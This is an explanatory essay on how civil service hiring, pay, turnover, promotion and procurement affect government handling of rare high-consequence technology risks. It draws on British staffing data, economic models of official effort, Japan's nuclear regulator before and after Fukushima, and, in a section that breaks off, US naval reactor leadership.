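# Civil service incentives and expertise for high-consequence technology risk

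## How careers, pay and buying shape government work on rare disasters

A civil service is the body of salaried officials who advise a government and carry out its decisions. In a permanent civil service, they keep their jobs when the governing party changes. A small number of them work on high-consequence technology risk, which is the risk of a rare event, caused or enabled by a technology, that could kill very many people or disable a country. They inspect reactors, plan for epidemics, look after nuclear weapons and, in the last few years, test advanced AI systems. No disaster happens in most years, which makes their work hard to judge and makes hiring, pay, promotion criteria and outside purchasing matter more than they would in a passport office.

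### Hiring, grades and the generalist

Before the 1850s, British ministers and their friends handed out government posts as favours. William Gladstone, then Chancellor, commissioned Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan to propose a better system, and their 1854 report became the founding document of the permanent service. Antonia Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave as Cabinet Secretary (Britain's most senior official), highlighted three of its recommendations, which were to recruit by examination, promote on merit, and place first appointments on a uniform footing. Romeo traces the British generalist to that uniform footing. Generalists are officials who move across subjects during their careers and win promotion for general administrative skill, whereas departments hire and promote specialists for their knowledge of one technical field,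 such as reactor physics or virology.

Every post carries a grade, and the grade sets the range of pay. It used to set more than that. When Romeo joined in 2000 as a Grade 7, she found six chairs with arms in her office; the next day the facilities team apologised, explained that those went with the grade above, and swapped them for four chairs without. At the top sits the senior civil service, which runs up to the permanent secretaries who head departments. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reported the latest official pay and staffing figures by grade:

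| Grade group | Median salary, 2026 | Share of staff, 2016 | Share of staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistants and officers | £28,020 | 37.9% | 24.5% |
| Executive officers | £32,140 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| Higher and senior executive officers | £43,930 | 24.1% | 31.3% |
| Grades 7 and 6 | £65,830 | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Senior civil service | £95,540 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The whole body came to 523,185 full-time equivalents in June 2026, by the count of the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

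Officials who want a promotion apply for an advertised post. A panel compares candidates with a description of the behaviour expected at that grade, relying mainly on an interview and on examples the candidates have written up. The panel does not usually receive a record of how the candidates' earlier projects turned out.

Other countries organise some of their experts into career corps. In France, top graduates of the École polytechnique can join the Corps des mines, a state body of engineers who move between ministries, regulators and industrial firms throughout their careers. The United States Public Health Service has a uniformed corps of doctors, nurses and other health professionals with its own ranks. In such corps, a person's reputation depends on colleagues who know the field, but those colleagues may also run the firms that the corps regulates. A new American president also fills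 about 4,000 posts by political appointment, about 1,300 of them with the Senate's consent. The president can put a professor or an executive straight in charge of an agency, but these appointees leave when the president does.

Defenders of generalist officials have a case. An epidemic involves hospitals, schools, borders and the Treasury at once, and an official who has worked in several departments is more likely to know how to get a decision from four ministers who disagree. The Fulton Committee, which reviewed the British civil service in 1968, accepted that the country needed good administrators but complained that the service still rested on the philosophy of the amateur. British governments have argued over that complaint ever since.

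### What a clean record reveals

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, independent of other years, an official who holds the post for *n* years will see at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 2% over two years and about 26% over thirty.

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official who does nothing to prevent it still has a 98% chance of finishing a two-year posting with a clean record. An official who works hard and halves the yearly risk to 0.5% has a 99% chance. Suppose a promotion panel thinks a candidate is equally likely to be either official. After two years without a disaster, it should raise its belief that the candidate is the hard worker from 50% to only 50.3%. Thirty years without a disaster would raise it to only about 54%.

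The panel learns more if a disaster happens within the two years. It should then lower its estimate of the chance that it has the hard worker to one in three. If panels blame whoever held the job, about a third of the people they blame will be hard workers who were unlucky.

If a disaster would cost £100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official who halves that risk for two years saves about £1 billion in expectation. That is a very large return on one person's salary, but the saving doesn't appear in any account. The cost of prevention, such as inspectors, a stockpile or a delay to somebody's project, appears immediately under the official's name. An official who neglects the risk can also usually expect a successor to face the consequences. Even if the disaster happens within thirty years, the chance that it first happens in the first two is only about one in thirteen.

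The example is deliberately simplified. Real posts produce other evidence, such as near misses, inspection findings, exercise results and whether the backup generator started. Someone who knows the field can learn a lot from this evidence, but a panel of generalists may struggle to, and may rely instead on things anybody can count, such as plans published and milestones met.

### Three models of official effort

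What happens when an employer rewards the things it can count? Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked this out in a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks. They assume a worker who divides effort between tasks, who dislikes risk, and who will do a moderate amount of work without any bonus because some work is more agreeable than none. The employer can measure one task and cannot measure the other. More effort on one makes effort on the other more tiresome. If the employer can only offer a bonus that rises in a straight line with the measured result, the best rate for it is:

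best bonus rate = (M − k × P) ÷ (1 + R)

M is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and P is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, which here is prevention. The worker drops k units of prevention for each extra unit of measured work. R increases with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of risk. If M is 1, P is 3 and k is 0.4, the numerator is 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2, so any bonus for the measured task does harm.

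Holmström and Milgrom offered this as an explanation of why so many employers pay flat salaries. It counters the common complaint that civil services fail to pay for performance. A flat salary may be the right choice for a post whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. But if promotion still depends on countable output, it acts as a bonus for that output even when the salary is flat.

Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole addressed that point in a 1999 paper on careers in government agencies. In their model, an official gets no performance pay and works hard to build a reputation. Nobody, including the official, knows how talented the official is. Observers see results, which mix talent, effort and luck, and revise their opinion. Effort is rewarded only to the extent that results change that opinion. In the simplest version, where the same talent serves every task, the reward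 for an extra unit of effort is V ÷ (nV + N), where V is how widely talent varies between people, N is how much luck varies, and n is the number of tasks. If V and N are equal, the reward is a half with one task and a fifth with four, because observers have three other results to consider and put less weight on each. An agency with many missions therefore gets less effort from its staff than an agency with one. Vague missions reduce effort further, because observers cannot tell what the official was trying to do.

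For rare disasters, the most important term is N, which measures how much luck varies. If luck varies ninety-nine times as much as talent, the career reward for effort falls to a hundredth of what it would be without luck, even when an agency has a single clear mission. A narrow focus removes confusion between missions, but it doesn't make officials' work easier to judge in years without a disaster. That requires people who understand the field to look at evidence other than whether the disaster happened.

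Sean Gailmard and John Patty's 2007 model examines why officials acquire expertise. An official can put effort into learning a policy field, but the knowledge has no value in any other job. Some officials, called "zealots" in the paper's title, care about the policy itself, while "slackers" do not. A legislature decides how much discretion to give them. Slackers never learn, because they gain nothing from it. Zealots learn if they expect to stay in the job and to have a say in decisions once they have learned. In this model, a government cannot have perfectly neutral experts, because only officials with views on the policy are willing to acquire the expertise.

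Gailmard and Patty's assumption that expertise has no value outside government does not hold everywhere. A virologist or a machine-learning engineer can sell the same knowledge to a firm, which gives them a reason to learn that the model leaves out, but also a reason to leave government. The model fits better where the knowledge is specific to government, such as how a given country licenses a reactor or which laboratories hold which pathogens. British officials have some job security in the civil service, but seldom in a particular post. If a field takes a year to learn, an official who moves on after two years can use that knowledge for one year, while an official who stays ten years can use it for nine. Officials also have little formal say, and the minister takes the credit and answers for failures. Romeo cites a 1943 Court of Appeal case that established the Carltona principle, under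 which the law treats an official's decision as the minister's.

### Turnover and pay in Britain

Turnover is the share of staff who leave or change posts in a year, and the figure depends on which moves are counted. *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, the Institute for Government's yearly survey of the civil service (Keenan, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026), puts it at 8.9% for 2024/25, down from 12.7% the year before. This figure includes people who left the civil service or moved to another department, as a share of headcount. It excludes moves within a department because the government does not publish them.

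The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* in principle counts a change of team or role as internal turnover. But an official who moves from a health department's pandemic team to its dentistry team is not counted in the 8.9%, even though the pandemic team has lost them just as if they had left the civil service.

The fall in turnover is only partly good news. In 2023/24, 7.5% of officials left government altogether, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*, so transfers between departments made up about 5 of the 12.7 points. Transfers then fell by 3 points in a single year. Keenan and colleagues suspect this was because of recruitment freezes, with departments advertising fewer jobs or advertising them to their own staff first. If so, moves within departments may even have risen. Turnover in individual departments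 can also change sharply from year to year. The Department of Health and Social Care lost more than half its staff in 2022/23 as people who had joined during the pandemic went elsewhere, then a quarter in 2023/24 and 10.5% the following year.

Time in post would be a better measure for rare risks, but one published figure for it had to be corrected. The Institute for Government's *Moving on*, written while departments were staffing up for Brexit, originally reported that senior officials stayed in post for less than two years on average. The Cabinet Office pointed out that this was how long they had already been in post on the day of the count. If everybody stayed exactly four years, a count on any given day would find them two years in on average. The average posting could therefore last anywhere from about two years to about four, depending on how unevenly people leave. This makes little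 difference to the worked example, since even four years at 1% a year gives a 4% chance of seeing the disaster.

The Institute blamed officials' moves on an open internal job market, in which anyone can apply for any job at any time, and a cap on pay that makes changing jobs the main way to get a pay rise. Until the 2010s, officials moved up a pay scale a little with each year of service. Governments ended this without introducing a general replacement. Departments also set their own pay below the senior grades, and the differences are large. In 2025, the median administrative assistant or officer earned £38,460 at the Department for Transport and £24,200 at the Ministry of Justice, for work at the same nominal grade.

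Senior officials have done worst. Keenan and colleagues found that their median salary was 24% lower in 2025 than in 2010 after inflation, while the median for the whole service was 0.4% higher. The overall median could rise because the figures compare whoever held each grade in each year, and the service has shifted towards better-paid grades. That shift is partly due to the automation of clerical work and partly due to grade inflation, as departments that could not raise someone's pay promoted them early or advertised the same job a grade up. Grade inflation costs money, and if a department promotes people to stop them leaving, the next panel can learn less from a promotion about how good they were. Markson reports the Institute's view that the problem is now easing, and its estimate that the overall median had reached 3.2% above its 2010 level by 2026. The senior median rose 3.2% in cash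 in the latest year, slightly less than the inflation that the overall figures imply.

*Whitehall Monitor 2026* also reports that the policy profession, the officials who advise ministers and draft plans and laws, grew by 116% between 2016 and 2025, counted in full-time equivalents. Only the digital and data profession grew faster, by 152%. Policy officials make up 6.9% of the civil service but 26% of its senior ranks. Some of the growth may reflect better records, because departments had no profession on file for 13% of staff in 2021, against 5% in 2025. The count can also include specialists, since a policy official can spend twenty years on nuclear waste. Still, these are the officials ministers meet most, and Keenan and colleagues doubt that ministers feel any better served now that their number has more than doubled.

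Some changes are under way. The digital profession lets strong performers earn more each year in the same role, and the Foreign Office sets a minimum term for some posts and has one of the lowest turnover rates in Whitehall. Romeo has acknowledged that a transfer is often the quickest way to a rise, and the government has set aside 1% of the senior pay bill for performance-related progression, according to EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026). If that money went to a tenth of senior officials, each would get a rise of about 10%, enough to keep some of them in their posts. Deciding what to reward is harder. Paying people to stay and to know their field is consistent with Gailmard and Patty's argument, but paying them for visible results in posts where success can't be seen conflicts with Holmström and Milgrom's.

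### Cummings's thesis and two replies

The angriest account of these problems comes from Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign to leave the European Union and then served as chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in 2019 and 2020. In *Dominic Cummings*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he makes three testable claims.

One claim is that failure does not harm officials' careers. Cummings told Patel that most of the people who were most wrong in 2020 went on to honours and promotions, while most of those who were right have left. He gives no list, and he was a party to the dispute he is judging. A fair test would fix the list of officials and decisions first, have outsiders assess the decisions, and then compare those officials' later careers with those of colleagues at the same grade. There are few British figures on this. In March 2025 the government announced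 a scheme for easing out under-performers by agreement. By August, Keenan and colleagues report, departments had put forward 30 people, in a service of over half a million. That fits the claim, though a five-month-old pilot scheme cannot prove much. On the other side, Cummings himself says that Johnson's team removed about half a dozen permanent secretaries in the summer of 2020. He would reply that only a prime minister can do this, and that Johnson soon lost interest.

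Cummings also claims that secrecy hides bad buying. When officials classify a failing programme, he argues, the public can no longer see the budget problem and the failure lasts longer. He applies this above all to nuclear weapons. A test would compare secret and open programmes on cost overrun and on the time between the first internal warning and cancellation. One of his own examples suggests that secrecy cannot be the only reason failing programmes survive. He says that defence officials admitted privately in 2020 that Watchkeeper, an army drone, was a disaster, and then carried on with it. But the programme was publicly known, newspapers reported its crashes, and the Ministry of Defence only announced its retirement in November 2024.

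The remaining claim is that the system keeps outsiders out, promoting "practically 100% internally", in Cummings's words. That figure is too high. Departments do hire outside specialists, sometimes at better salaries than insiders at the same grade, and since 2022 they have had to open senior posts to external applicants by default. A narrower version of the claim would need testing, by checking whether outsiders reach the posts with authority over a technical risk and whether they last once there. Romeo arrived on a one-year economist's contract in 2000 and has never left, which is much closer to the usual route to the top.

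Sam Freedman, who advised ministers at the Department for Education while Cummings was there, agrees with him that the British state works badly but disagrees about why. In *Failed State* (2024) he blames overcentralisation. Too many decisions come to too few people in Whitehall, Parliament is too weak to catch their mistakes, and the pace of the news pushes ministers towards announcements. Cummings wants a prime minister with more power over officials and a better team around him. If Freedman is right, that would send even more decisions to the same few people. Cummings's own stories lend Freedman some support. In March 2020, by Cummings's account, it took the Prime Minister's personal order to send aircraft to China for protective equipment that the health service needed within weeks. Cummings takes this as proof that the bureaucracy cannot act, but it could as easily show that nobody lower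 down had permission to.

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America and was deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, also emphasizes permission. In *Recoding America* (2023) she argues that legislators and oversight bodies pile up procedural rules, that each layer of administration reads them more strictly than the last, and that officials learn to defend themselves by showing that they followed the process. She describes a technology manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs who had trained his team to have no opinion on what they were told to build, so they would build a concrete boat if the requirements called for one. His approach made sense, because officials who follow the rules are safe even if the result is bad, while those who break them may face an inquiry even if the result is good.

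Pahlka's account and Cummings's lead to different predictions. If rules are the main cause, the same officials should do well once freed from them. If promotion has put the wrong people in charge, freeing them will change little, and new people should do better even under the old rules. Cummings offers evidence for both. He describes data projects that took two and a half years, of which the work itself took eight to twelve weeks and the rest went on emails about legal permissions. This supports Pahlka's account, since better people would not have shortened the emails by much. But when he and the then Cabinet Secretary told procurement and personnel staff to drop the normal rules for rapid Covid testing, everyone nodded, and a week later nothing had changed until he threatened dismissals. People whose careers have depended on a rule evidently keep following it after it has been formally lifted.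 The two causes are hard to separate because they probably reinforce each other, and because Cummings's favourite successes changed the people and the rules together.

### Buying, and knowing what one has bought

Governments buy most of what they use against rare disasters: reactors, submarines, vaccines, protective suits, software, advice. Buying bears on careers in two ways.

A procurement record is the history of cost, delay and performance in what a department or one of its officials has bought. It is about the closest thing to hard evidence of judgment that government work produces. An appointment panel can learn almost nothing from a disaster that never happened. It can learn something from a vaccine contract that delivered eighteen months late, and a good deal from a run of ten contracts. A government that wanted able people in charge of prevention could reasonably use these records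 to choose them.

Frequent turnover makes it hard to attribute a project's results to the people responsible. A weapons programme or a large computer system can easily take twelve years. If its leader changes every two years, it will have six leaders, and any overrun will usually surface under someone who did not sign the contract. The person who did may have been promoted three times since. *Moving on* identifies disruptive changes of leadership as one reason Universal Credit, Britain's overhaul of welfare payments, went wrong. To make responsibility clear, the British government names a senior responsible owner to answer for the delivery of each major project, but this helps only if the owner stays long enough to deliver something.

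Government also brings in people by buying their services. An outside expert (someone who advises or works for government without a permanent post) may come as an unpaid adviser, on loan from a university or firm, on a fixed-term contract of employment, or through a contractor. Pay rules encourage departments to use contractors. The median official at Grades 7 and 6 earns £65,830. Without a special technical allowance, a department that cannot offer a virologist double that can often hire a firm that supplies the same virologist by the day. At an illustrative £1,000 a day, the department would spend more than the median official's annual salary in about thirteen weeks. It also loses the virologist's knowledge when the contract ends.

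Buying in expertise is sometimes sensible, since not every ministry needs a permanent staff of tsunami modellers, but a department still needs to be able to tell good advice from bad. Engineers and nuclear regulators use the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation with enough expertise of its own to specify what it buys and judge what it receives. Its staff must be able to write requirements that a supplier cannot evade, notice when the cheapest bid relies on a part that does not exist, recognise when "a minor integration issue" means another year's delay, and test what arrives. A generalist can run a fair competition and still fail at all of these tasks.

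Cummings gives a small example, supported only by his own account. In 2019 he found that the Prime Minister's office had no system for sharing documents. Two parts of the security apparatus disagreed about which commercial product was easier for China and Russia to spy on, and nobody in the building could settle it. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built an interim system. He told Patel that four years later the argument was still going, and officials had decided to pay consultants millions of pounds for a year-long study, which its recipients will have to evaluate.

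Voluntary exit schemes can also reduce the same capacity. By August 2025, departments had applied for 8,586 redundancies and voluntary exits, at an estimated cost of over half a billion pounds. Keenan and colleagues warn that good people will be among those who leave. Staff who have another job lined up are the most likely to accept, and specialists are well placed to have one. A department may then hire them back through a firm.

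Citizens can follow some of this through contract notices, which show what a public body bought, from whom and for how much. The notices do not record whether the goods worked or who in the department chose them, and for secret work there may be no notice. Anyone who wants to connect a purchase with a career has to use audit reports, parliamentary evidence and appointment announcements, usually years afterwards.

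## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible for making sure TEPCO ran it safely. Investigators later put much of the blame on NISA, particularly on what its officials knew and where they expected to work next.

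### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

The government set up NISA in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. NISA's career officials belonged to the ministry and, by its custom, rotated to a new post every few years. An official who delayed a reactor could expect to work next for colleagues who wanted it running. If officials work to impress whoever will judge them later, as the career-concerns model assumes, this arrangement is a poor one even when every official is honest.

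Rotation also limited the regulator's technical knowledge. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA on the day of the tsunami, had studied economics and joined the agency in 2009 from a METI post dealing with retail and distribution. He later testified that he left the Prime Minister's office on the first evening because he thought somebody with technical knowledge should be there instead.

Much of the technical knowledge was in a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES). The government founded it to carry out part of the inspections and the safety analysis after TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records. JNES's engineers did not rotate through the ministry, but they could not make regulatory decisions. Those decisions were made on advice by NISA's officials, some of whom were new to the field.

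NISA relied on the utilities for knowledge of particular plants. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2022) follows one case through court records. The government revised its seismic design guide in 2006, and NISA asked each utility to check its existing plants against the new version, including for tsunami risk. TEPCO's civil engineers used a 2002 government forecast that a magnitude-8 class tsunami earthquake was possible anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench. In spring 2008, a firm working for TEPCO calculated from this forecast that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, where the site stood at 10 metres. The engineers began studying a breakwater and a seawall. That July, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the forecast and would not change the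 design height until the society answered. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The forecast had been public since 2002, so a regulator with its own tsunami modellers could have run the same calculation years earlier. Yukinobu Okamura, an outside geologist on one of NISA's review panels, warned the agency about the great tsunami of 869 at a meeting in June 2009, but NISA did not make TEPCO act on the warning. The case also suggests that expertise alone does not prevent disasters, because TEPCO's experts recommended countermeasures and managers in the company's own nuclear division overruled them.

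Jobs after retirement brought officials and the industry closer. Ministries traditionally found jobs for departing senior officials in the industries they had overseen, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". METI counted 68 former officials who had become executives or advisers at power companies over fifty years. Toru Ishida, who ran METI's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned that April. Even a few such jobs, little more than one a year across a dozen companies, are enough to give many senior officials a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

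### The Diet commission and the argument over culture

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission in December 2011. Its ten members included two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers and a journalist, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, made nine trips to nuclear plants and three trips abroad, and surveyed displaced residents and people who worked at Fukushima Daiichi during the accident. In July 2012 it reported that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company.

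The commission found that the regulators had become captives of the companies, partly because they lacked expertise. They avoided direct responsibility by putting off new rules and letting companies take voluntary measures instead. 原子力規制庁, the secretariat of the authority that replaced NISA, quotes this finding in its recruitment slides. Capture does not require bribery, because an official who cannot check a utility's calculation has to take the utility's word for it. The commission recommended hiring staff of an international standard and banning them, from the start and without exceptions, from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

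Hearings are good evidence of what NISA's officials did not know, but weaker evidence of why. The officials rotated between posts, answered to METI and regulated companies with many more engineers, all at the same time. Researchers cannot determine how much each condition contributed to the gaps in knowledge from interviews, or from a reform that changed all three together.

The commission's chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a broader explanation in his foreword to the English edition, NAIIC (2012). He called the disaster "made in Japan" and traced it to habits such as obedience, groupism and a reluctance to question authority. He added that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility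 for it. Industries have also captured regulators in many countries with different cultures.

Kurokawa's Japanese foreword is more useful on careers, because a government can change personnel rules much more easily than a national character. He blamed the recruitment of graduates in a single yearly intake, promotion by seniority and employment for life. He wrote that these practices had produced elites who climbed one track by year of entry and saw it as their duty to follow precedent and protect their organisation. Officials have continued to use the cultural explanation. *原子力分野の人材基盤と育成について* (Muroya, 2026), a talk by a senior official of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, presents eleven traits that a 2023 forum on safety culture found in Japan's nuclear sector. They include fear of failure, not speaking frankly and seniority, which is also a promotion rule.

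### The reform, step by step

The Diet passed the law creating a new regulator on 20 June 2012, two weeks before its own commission reported. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened on 19 September. The Prime Minister appoints its chair and four commissioners with the Diet's consent. They make the decisions, and a secretariat does the daily work. The authority took over NISA's nuclear work, the functions of the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, and nuclear responsibilities from the education ministry. Its legal form lets it act without instructions from a minister.

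The rule on careers was more contested. Sekine's *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* reported that the government first planned to bar only seven senior officials of the 485-member agency from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Opposition parties wanted the ban to cover everyone, and the then-governing Democratic Party gave way, according to *主張/異動ルールの緩和/原子力規制の独立をくずすな* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's daily paper, しんぶん赤旗. The Communists were among those opposition parties, as was the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which now governs and wants to relax the rule.

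If the worry is that officials will try to please a future employer, the rule should bind junior officials, because a 30-year-old has decades of postings ahead and a 57-year-old director has few. The government's plan to bind senior officials still had some logic, because they sign the decisions.

The "no-return rule" had exceptions from the beginning. For the first five years, the law allowed officials to transfer back if their motivation or aptitude gave a compelling reason. The rule bars moves to government organisations in charge of promoting nuclear power, but it is open to argument which parts of a large ministry that covers. Separate restrictions cover jobs that officials take in the nuclear industry after leaving the regulator.

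In January 2013 a senior official, Tetsuo Nayuki, met alone with three people from the Japan Atomic Power Company, although the authority's rules required at least two staff at such meetings. He gave them a draft assessment of faults under their Tsuruga plant, six days before its planned publication. The authority admonished him and sent him to the education ministry, which oversees nuclear research, according to the transcript of its briefing, 原子力規制庁 (2013). This early case showed how useful a transfer could be for removing an official quickly, even though it was the kind of move that the rule on staff transfers was meant to discourage.

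The authority absorbed JNES in March 2014. JNES's engineers became civil servants, and the secretariat roughly doubled in size. The merger was probably the largest single gain in expertise, since it put analysts and decision-makers in one organisation. It also brought in a large group of experienced engineers who would retire within a few years of each other.

### Skills and ages since 2012

A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the new authority in January 2016. The IAEA announced that the authority had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed stronger technical competence, with more reactors about to restart. Inspection was the weak point, and Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the team, wanted inspectors to be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time (Claims Journal, 2016). A Japanese regulator who had assisted the team said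 that an earlier mission had raised the inspection problem in 2007 and Japan had never acted. The Diet responded to the 2016 review by amending the law in 2017, and a new inspection system with free access began in 2020.

Staffing proved harder to fix. Another team came in January and February 2026 and made 24 recommendations. It advised the authority to draw up a comprehensive plan for securing enough competent staff, and advised the government to support staff mobility and give the authority more flexibility in personnel matters. These reviews have limits as evidence. The host invites the team and writes a long self-assessment beforehand, as the authority (原子力規制委員会) describes in its annual report. In a two-week visit, a team can see whether a training plan exists but will struggle to tell whether an inspector would notice a bad weld.

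The authority's own numbers are more telling. They appear in 原子力規制庁's *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026), a personnel strategy that the secretariat put to the commissioners on 2 September 2026:

| Group | Share aged 50 or over |
|---|---|
| All staff | 46% |
| Technical staff | about 55% |
| Staff who review safety applications | 38% |
| Inspection staff | 69% |

Of the 178 people in inspection, 122 are 50 or over, including 62 who are past 60. The authority's secretariat expects many retirements and names reactor physics, nuclear fuel and the earthquake resistance of equipment as subjects in which it may lose knowledge. About 70% of staff over 40 joined in mid-career, so the authority has depended on other employers to train its people. Its mid-career hires of reviewers and inspectors fell from 59 in the five fiscal years from 2013 to 31 in the five from 2021. Only 16% of recent mid-career applicants,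 or about 29 people a year, wanted review or inspection work.

Keeping staff is less of a problem. In fiscal 2025, 46 people left, 35 of them aged 60 or over. That is a little over 4% of the 1,064 employees reported for 2025 in CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026). The figure excludes moves inside the authority and is only roughly comparable with Whitehall's 8.9%. However, the secretariat says that losing people in their thirties, whom it has already trained, hurts badly.

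The authority also borrows staff from industry. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, found secondees from regulated companies and their subcontractors in licensing departments, regional offices and research. Secondees cannot work on matters concerning their own company or hold a post that could approve its licences. CNIC concedes that their share of the staff is not particularly high, though it has grown since 2012. Under its personnel strategy, the authority would go further and consider posting some mid-career recruits to inspection offices connected with their previous job, with precautions against overly close ties. Such recruits would know where to look for problems, but they may have friends among the people they inspect.

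### Who runs the authority, and whether it can refuse

All three chairs so far have been scientists. Shunichi Tanaka and Toyoshi Fuketa came from national nuclear research institutes, and Shinsuke Yamanaka, who took over in 2022, was a professor of nuclear engineering. Unlike NISA's heads, none had risen through METI. The secretariat's early chiefs, however, came from the police, the environment ministry and METI, and in July 2022 former METI officials took its top three posts for the first time.

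That same month the secretariat began undisclosed talks with METI about letting reactors run longer. *エネ庁協議資料が示す規制と推進の一体化* (松久保, 2023), a CNIC presentation, gives the dates. The meetings and calls started on 28 July, about four weeks before the Prime Minister publicly asked for a review of reactor lifetimes and two months before the commissioners told their staff to arrange a hearing with METI. CNIC published internal papers on 21 December, and the secretariat confirmed the talks six days later. In January a secretariat employee collected METI's documents from a METI official at Kasumigaseki station, because the secretariat had thrown away its own annotated copies.

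Yamanaka said he did not think anyone had compromised the authority's independence, but he told staff to publish records of their meetings with organisations covered by the no-return rule (原子力規制委員会, 2022). The affair shows a limit of the rule. These officials could not go back to METI's nuclear offices, so hope of a better job there is a poor explanation for what they did. Their shared background may explain it better, or the ministries' usual practice of settling a law among themselves before outsiders hear of it. Publishing records of meetings addresses that more directly than a ban on transfers does.

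Two events are hard to reconcile with the idea that Japanese culture makes a firm regulator impossible. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner, the company to which Nayuki had leaked the draft, could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal under the standards introduced after Fukushima. In 2023 the commissioner Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted openly against his four colleagues over the new rules on reactor lifetimes.

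Critics say the regulator is returning to its pre-Fukushima habits. 満田 (2026), in *劣化する原子力規制*, a presentation for the campaign group FoE Japan, complains that the authority meets repeatedly with the industry's association but never with critical experts. It also cites a citizens' group's charge that reviewers did not check the original data on ageing at the Takahama 1 reactor. If that is right, the regulator is again relying on a utility's account of its own plant, and a shortage of experienced reviewers would increase that reliance.

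### The price of not going back

Under the no-return rule, young officials who join the authority give up the chance to work on trade, energy and industrial policy at METI and to compete for senior posts across that ministry. The authority has only about a thousand staff and a short career ladder. In a 2025 survey, fewer than half of its staff said they had somebody to consult about their career, or a senior colleague they would like to resemble.

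The best evidence on whether the rule has deterred people from joining the authority is a gap in its staff list. Excluding secondees and people promoted from the general grades, nobody on its senior career track entered government between 2004 and 2013. Most officials who entered in those years were still junior when the authority opened, so they had the most years of their careers at stake in a permanent move. We would expect this gap if the rule deterred them, but NISA may have had few such officials to begin with, and some may have joined the authority and later left.

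Other evidence suggests that the secretariat's recruitment problems have a different cause. The no-return rule should deter administrative officials most, because they would normally move around the ministries, yet the secretariat finds them easier to recruit than it used to. It struggles to recruit engineers, as does the whole nuclear industry. Reactor construction in Japan has been halted since 2011, and fewer students choose nuclear subjects (The Japan News, *Government to Establish 'Command Center' for Developing Nuclear Power Personnel*, 2026). The restrictions on returning to industry matter much more to an engineer from a reactor manufacturer, who was never going to become a METI official. Nobody seems to have asked the people who decided against applying why they did so.

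On 8 June 2026 the LDP proposed to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the government relax the rule, citing the IAEA's advice on mobility. The IAEA's recommendation, as the secretariat reproduces it, is for mobility and flexibility and does not mention the rule. On 17 June Yamanaka told an upper house committee that the IAEA had recommended changing the rule, but that the change would raise concerns about independence and needed careful study. The September strategy commits the authority only to sorting out the problems the rule creates.

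Much of the mobility the IAEA wants is possible with the rule in place. The authority can exchange staff with universities, local governments, foreign regulators and ministries that have no role in promoting reactors, and its strategy proposes more such exchanges. It could also raise specialists' pay as their skills grow, so that they do not have to become managers to earn more. Long tenure can still be a good career if the work carries enough standing, as it does in the American navy's reactor programme. Letting officials return to METI's nuclear offices would add another career path, but of all these options it would give them the strongest reason to be lenient when regulating reactors.

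## Nuclear submarines in the United States and Britain

The United States Navy has run reactors at sea since January 1955, when the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power. The Royal Navy followed in 1963 with HMS *Dreadnought*. Its reactor came from the American firm Westinghouse, and Rolls-Royce developed its later British designs from that plant. The two navies therefore operate closely related reactors, but they choose and keep the people in charge of them very differently. Admiral James Caldwell ran the American reactor programme from 2015 until January 2024. In Britain, a network of ministry teams, naval bases, agencies and contractors known as the defence nuclear enterprise builds and maintains the country's submarines and nuclear warheads. It had at least three heads over the same years.

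### An eight-year job in two departments

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, built up the organisation now called Naval Reactors from the late 1940s and ran it until January 1982, when the Reagan administration retired him at 82. On 1 February President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which set the terms of the job for Rickover's successors (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the president must approve the appointment. The term is eight years, which the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can shorten or extend only if both agree. A later president could have revoked the order with a signature, so Congress put it into law in 1984, and the eight-year term remains in the US Code.

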